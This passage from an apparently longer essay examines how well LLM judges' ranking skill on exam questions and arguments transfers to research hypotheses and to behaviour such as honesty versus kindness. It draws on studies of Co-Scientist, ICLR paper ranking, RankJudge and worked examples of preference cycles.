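The model agreed with the workers 53% of the time, only about six percentage points more often than a judge who always answers "A". The paper describes this agreement as moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.493. But it also reports a kappa of 0.286 for random answers and about 0.43 for always answering "A", when both should be close to zero by definition. The workers chose A about 47% of the time, B about 40% and a tie about 13%. If the model's answers were split in similar proportions, 53% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.2.

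Some of the disagreement must come from the workers, because only one worker judged each pair. Their rankings should be less noisy than their individual answers, since each argument was in about 22 comparisons. Even so, no model's rankings correlated with the workers' rankings at an average rho above 0.48 across the three dimensions.

The models' rankings agreed much better with each other, with a rho of 0.82 between Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 70B. Noise in the human ranking could in principle explain the difference, because it lowers the models' correlation with people but not with each other. A standard correction for noise divides a correlation by the square root of the reliability. For this to raise 0.48 to 0.82, the workers' ranking would need a reliability of only about 0.34. That seems too low for a ranking based on 22 comparisons per argument, since it is slightly below the 0.37 that *Better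 Together* found for a single trained rater's scores. The two models therefore probably share preferences that people don't have.

The similar results across dimensions give premise 3 some support, because a judge skilled only in logic should have done worse on rhetoric. However, the workers may instead have formed one overall impression of each argument and used it to answer all three questions.

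The study also includes a judge that was reliable but not valid. Olmo2 7B tended to pick argument B and answered each question the same way in all three runs, but the correlation (rho) between its rankings and the workers' was between -0.10 and 0.00.

These models are several generations old, and newer ones may come closer to human opinion. But the results show that we can't assume an LLM judges arguments, let alone behaviour, the way people do.

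### From science questions to research hypotheses

Two systems that generate research ideas use a ranking method on a task without recorded outcomes, after the method was tested on a task that had them. Neither system ranks behaviour, but a developer who wanted to do so would have to transfer the method in the same way.

Google's Co-Scientist uses the Gemini 2.0 models to write research hypotheses, compare them in pairs and write new ones based on the winners. Every hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200. The system compares top-ranked hypotheses through a debate over several turns, and the rest in a single turn. It favours pairs of similar hypotheses and gives priority to hypotheses that are new or highly ranked.

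Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, checked these ratings on the diamond set of GPQA. They gave the system each question as a research goal, grouped its answers by Elo rating and calculated the share of correct answers in each group. Higher-rated answers were correct more often. Easier questions in some groups could have explained this, so the researchers also measured Gemini 2.0's accuracy on the same questions without the system. In a separate analysis, higher-ranked answers to the same question were also more accurate on average. The top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions.

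They then used Elo ratings to measure progress on 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine. Hypotheses from later in a run were rated higher than earlier ones, which the researchers take as a sign of rising quality. However, Co-Scientist writes later hypotheses partly in response to its own reviews and debates, so their ratings could rise because they suit the judge better, even if the science is no better. Researchers could check for this on GPQA with the answer key, but the research goals have none, and Gottweis and colleagues note that the ratings aren't based on independent ground truth.

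The researchers asked experts to rank the outputs of four systems on 11 of the goals, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. But random rankings would average 2.5, with a standard error of 0.34 over 11 goals, so the experts' preference was hardly distinguishable from chance. Co-Scientist also received the highest average ratings for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). The researchers call the evaluation small and say reliable conclusions need further studies.

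Another part of the work measures the transfer more directly. Co-Scientist also reviews hypotheses one at a time and gives each a score. The researchers calculated how well these scores separate correct ideas from wrong ones, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct idea scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. They did this for GPQA and for a set of hypotheses from biology papers that were published after the model's training data ended:

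| Reviews | GPQA | Hypotheses from new papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.629 | 0.521 |
| With guidance on recurring problems | 0.634 | 0.597 |

The standard reviews were clearly better than chance on GPQA but only slightly better than chance on the hypotheses. Adding guidance closed much of this gap. A developer who looked only at the GPQA results would have concluded that the guidance was nearly useless. The reviewer scored each item separately instead of making forced choices, so pairwise comparisons might transfer better, but the example shows that results on exam questions can be a poor predictor of performance on other tasks.

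Laboratory experiments provide an independent check on some hypotheses. Experts chose five drugs from Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked candidates for treating a form of leukaemia, and three of them inhibited cancer cells. One of three further candidates with no earlier evidence for this use also inhibited them. This is good evidence that the system can suggest promising drugs. The experiments don't test the ranking, because that would require testing low-ranked candidates too. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) similarly argues that results of this kind support only the claim that the system generated candidates that worked in laboratory tests under expert guidance.

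Errors on hypotheses also vary greatly between judges. In *ResearchBench* (2025), LLMs compared pairs of research hypotheses, and many strongly preferred whichever came first. Llama 3.1 8B contradicted itself 91.67% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 19.17%. Many models were right only about half the time. But for Co-Scientist, the debate instructions almost eliminated position bias. Premise 4 may therefore hold for one judge and set of instructions but not for another.

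### From conference papers to research ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) first tested their ranker on real papers. They took 1,200 submissions about LLMs to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, and rewrote them as project proposals. They then paired accepted papers with rejected ones and asked models which paper in each pair had been accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 71.4% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 63.5% and GPT-4o 61.1%. The models did poorly when asked to predict a paper's score or acceptance directly.

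To rank all the papers, the researchers used a Swiss-system tournament, which pairs papers with similar numbers of wins. They compared the average review scores of the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked papers after different numbers of rounds:

| | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds | 6 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten highest-ranked papers | 6.28 | 6.14 | 5.83 | 5.94 | 6.42 | 6.11 |
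| Ten lowest-ranked papers | 5.72 | 5.24 | 4.86 | 4.99 | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| Difference | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.73 | 1.30 |

They chose five rounds because the gap between the two groups was largest at that point. Five rounds take 3,000 comparisons, while a round robin would take 719,400. The gap is positive in all six results, so the ranker separated good papers from bad ones. But the size of the gap is uncertain, and picking the best of the six results probably overstates it. If the review scores in each group of ten had a standard deviation of 1.2, the gap would have a standard error of about 0.5. The tournament also can't identify a top ten, because half of the undefeated papers win in each round, which leaves about 37 undefeated after five.

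Si and colleagues then applied the ranker to ideas that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written itself. The model generated 4,000 ideas for each of seven topics, and about 200 per topic were not duplicates. One of the researchers also picked the 49 best ideas by hand, and 17 of these were among the ranker's 49 picks.

If both had picked at random, about two ideas would have matched, so the ranker and the expert agreed far more often than chance would predict. Most of their choices still differed, but one person's choices are a weak standard, since two experts might disagree as much. Si and colleagues themselves conclude that LLMs "cannot currently serve as reliable evaluators" of research ideas, though this was in 2024.

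There are good reasons to expect rankings to be somewhat less accurate for generated ideas than for papers. The proposals based on papers described finished projects, from which researchers had often dropped whatever didn't work, while the generated ideas were untested. The generated ideas also came from one model working on the same few topics, so they may have been closer in quality than the conference papers, which would make them harder to rank.

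*LigBench* (2026) moves from judging papers to judging ideas by having an LLM compare each new idea with related papers from a collection of 11,164 conference papers. The results update the idea's Elo scores for overall rating, contribution and soundness. Comparing ideas with known papers gives the scores a clearer meaning than comparing ideas only with each other. But if the judge favours ideas written by LLMs, all of those ideas will score too high, and more comparisons won't correct the error.

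### Do the best judges lead everywhere?

If comparing quality is a general skill, the judges that lead in one domain should also lead in others. *RankJudge* (2026) rates LLM judges on synthetic multi-turn test cases about machine learning, biomedicine and finance. These are the Elo ratings of the top six:

| Judge | Machine learning | Biomedicine | Finance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1992 | 1910 | 1933 |
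| GPT-5.5 | 1854 | 1852 | 1850 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1665 | 1759 | 1713 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1743 | 1732 | 1634 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1755 | 1707 | 1624 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1708 | 1671 | 1662 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 take the top two places in every domain, which fits the idea of a general skill. The other four models' order in machine learning is the exact reverse of their order in finance. This may be chance, because the 95% confidence intervals extend at least 76 points in each direction.

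However, all three domains are technical, including finance, where *RankJudge* attributes the lower ratings to the numerical reasoning that company reports require. The results therefore suggest skill carries over between technical subjects, but they don't show whether the same two judges would lead on safety, creative writing or kindness. Among the studies of behaviour, the one on replies to hateful messages gives some reason for doubt, since its best kappa was 0.245 for coherence but only 0.035 for suitability.

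Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, compare the reliability of LLM judges across different aspects of the same texts. Their version of the Bradley-Terry model combines comparisons from several judges and estimates each judge's reliability without human labels. Judges with higher estimated reliability also had fewer cycles. The researchers tried estimating reliability separately for each aspect of quality, such as the coherence of a summary, but found that a single value per judge was often enough. They conclude that reliability is largely stable across aspects.

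This supports premises 3 and 4, but only for reliability. A judge that always picks the longer summary would also look equally reliable on every aspect. The aspects of a good summary are also more similar to each other than reasoning is to kindness.

### An honest answer and a kind one

The premises can be applied to a single hard pair of responses. Someone has spent six years on a novel and asks whether it is ready to send to literary agents. The blunt response says no, because the plot starts on page 100 and the dialogue is stiff. It is accurate but offers no encouragement. The evasive response praises the writer's dedication, says every author's path is different and never answers the question.

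A judge who is good at comparing arguments should do well on the part of this task that depends on evidence. Such a judge can check the manuscript to see whether the plot starts on page 100, and can tell from a careful reading that the evasive response avoids the question.

The judge then has to weigh the coldness of the blunt response against the evasion in the other, and skill at judging reasoning doesn't settle that. Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose the blunt response. In the flying-licence problem, we could show that the other 40 were wrong, because the correct probability is 67%. Here they may care more about how the writer feels. Adding 1,000 raters would give a more precise estimate of how many people prefer each response, but wouldn't show which is better.

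The wording of the question makes a large difference. Most judges would probably say the blunt response is more honest, but they might disagree about which is kinder, since the evasive response could lead to a year of rejections. If the question is just which response is better, each judge has to decide how to weigh honesty against kindness, and the forced choice doesn't record that decision.

### Cycles that more raters do not remove

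Now add a tactful response, which mentions the slow start but softens the criticism. Suppose all raters agree on how honest and warm each response is, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Response | Honesty | Warmth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blunt | 9 | 2 |
| Tactful | 7 | 5 |
| Evasive | 5 | 8 |

The raters also share a sensible rule. If two responses differ in honesty by more than three points, they choose the more honest one. Otherwise they treat the two as honest enough and choose the warmer one.

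By this rule, tactful beats blunt and evasive beats tactful, because each pair differs by only two points in honesty. But blunt beats evasive, because they differ by four. The rule therefore produces a cycle even when nobody makes a mistake.

Suppose each rater follows the rule 80% of the time and errs at random otherwise. More raters per pair then make a cycle more likely:

| Raters per pair | Majority follows the rule on a pair | The three pairs form a cycle |
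| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | 90% | 72% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 99% |

When raters make random errors around a true order, a majority vote of 15 raters removes most cycles. Here the errors were hiding the cycle, and a majority vote with more raters reveals it. Extra raters therefore help identify which kind of cycle is present, but they can't produce a ranking that fits all three preferences.

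A cycle can also arise in the combined ratings when every rater is transitive. The earlier example with coding, maths and writing prompts would show this if three equally large groups of raters with different priorities replaced the three groups of prompts. Checking each rater separately would find no cycles.

One way to prevent these cycles is to fix the weight of each trait and add up the scores, since totals can always be ranked:

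| Weight on honesty | Blunt | Tactful | Evasive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 6.9 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| 60% | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

But the ranking reverses completely as the weight rises from 50% to 70%. Someone has to choose the weight, and a judge's accuracy on maths problems doesn't help with that choice. Ranking the responses separately for honesty and for warmth avoids the choice but produces two rankings.

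It is unclear how often such conflicts occur in practice. In EigenBench's small forced-choice test, only 3% to 6% of triplets were cyclic when judges first reflected on each response. This suggests that the conflicts are rare in ordinary conversations, but most questions on Reddit don't force a choice between honesty and kindness, so a developer who deliberately collects hard cases would probably find more.

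### The best case for transfer

The argument is much stronger for narrow questions than for overall judgments of behaviour. Evidence can largely settle whether a response answers the question, contradicts itself or claims to have run a test that it never ran. Comparing two responses on such points is similar to comparing two explanations of an answer, so premise 3 is plausible for these questions.

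It is also stronger when the aim is to avoid clearly bad behaviour. If people agree on which responses are acceptable, then acceptable and unacceptable responses play the same role as right and wrong answers in a knockout. Cycles among the acceptable responses then do no harm, as long as the judge is more likely than not to pick the acceptable response whenever it is paired with an unacceptable one. EigenBench and Bloom both detected most of the large differences in character that their researchers had deliberately created, so current judges may often meet this condition when the bad behaviour is blatant.

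Cycles may also matter less for whole models than for single responses. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) ranked LLM agents on their performance in simulated situations that call for cooperation. It used Elo ratings and three other methods, including Copeland scores, and all four put the same three agents at the top. If cycles had strongly affected the results, the rankings would probably have differed. But all four methods ranked the same agents in the same contest, so their agreement doesn't show whether the contest measures cooperation well.

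### The case against it

This narrower case doesn't support ranking similar responses by kindness in general. Judges find close pairs hardest, and a comparison tree has to include them. The human raters' accuracy varied widely even between reasoning problems, and Co-Scientist's standard reviews lost most of their advantage over chance when the task changed from exam questions to hypotheses. Experiments can eventually show whether a hypothesis was right, so hypotheses are closer to exam questions than behaviour is.

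The problem grows when developers use the ranking to select responses. Suppose a judge's preferences have a correlation of 0.48 with people's, as Llama 70B's do on arguments, and a developer selects the response the judge ranks highest out of 100. If quality follows a normal distribution, that response will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average by the judge's standard, but only about 1.2 above average by people's. It will also be about 2.2 above average in qualities that raise the judge's ranking but are unrelated to people's preferences.

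The selected response is still better than a random one, but it stands out more for matching the judge's own taste than for its quality. On a maths problem, an answer key would show how much of the selection failed to improve quality. For kindness, a developer would need human judgments of the same kind of response to estimate at all how well the judge's choices correlate with quality, and a high GPQA score can't replace those judgments.
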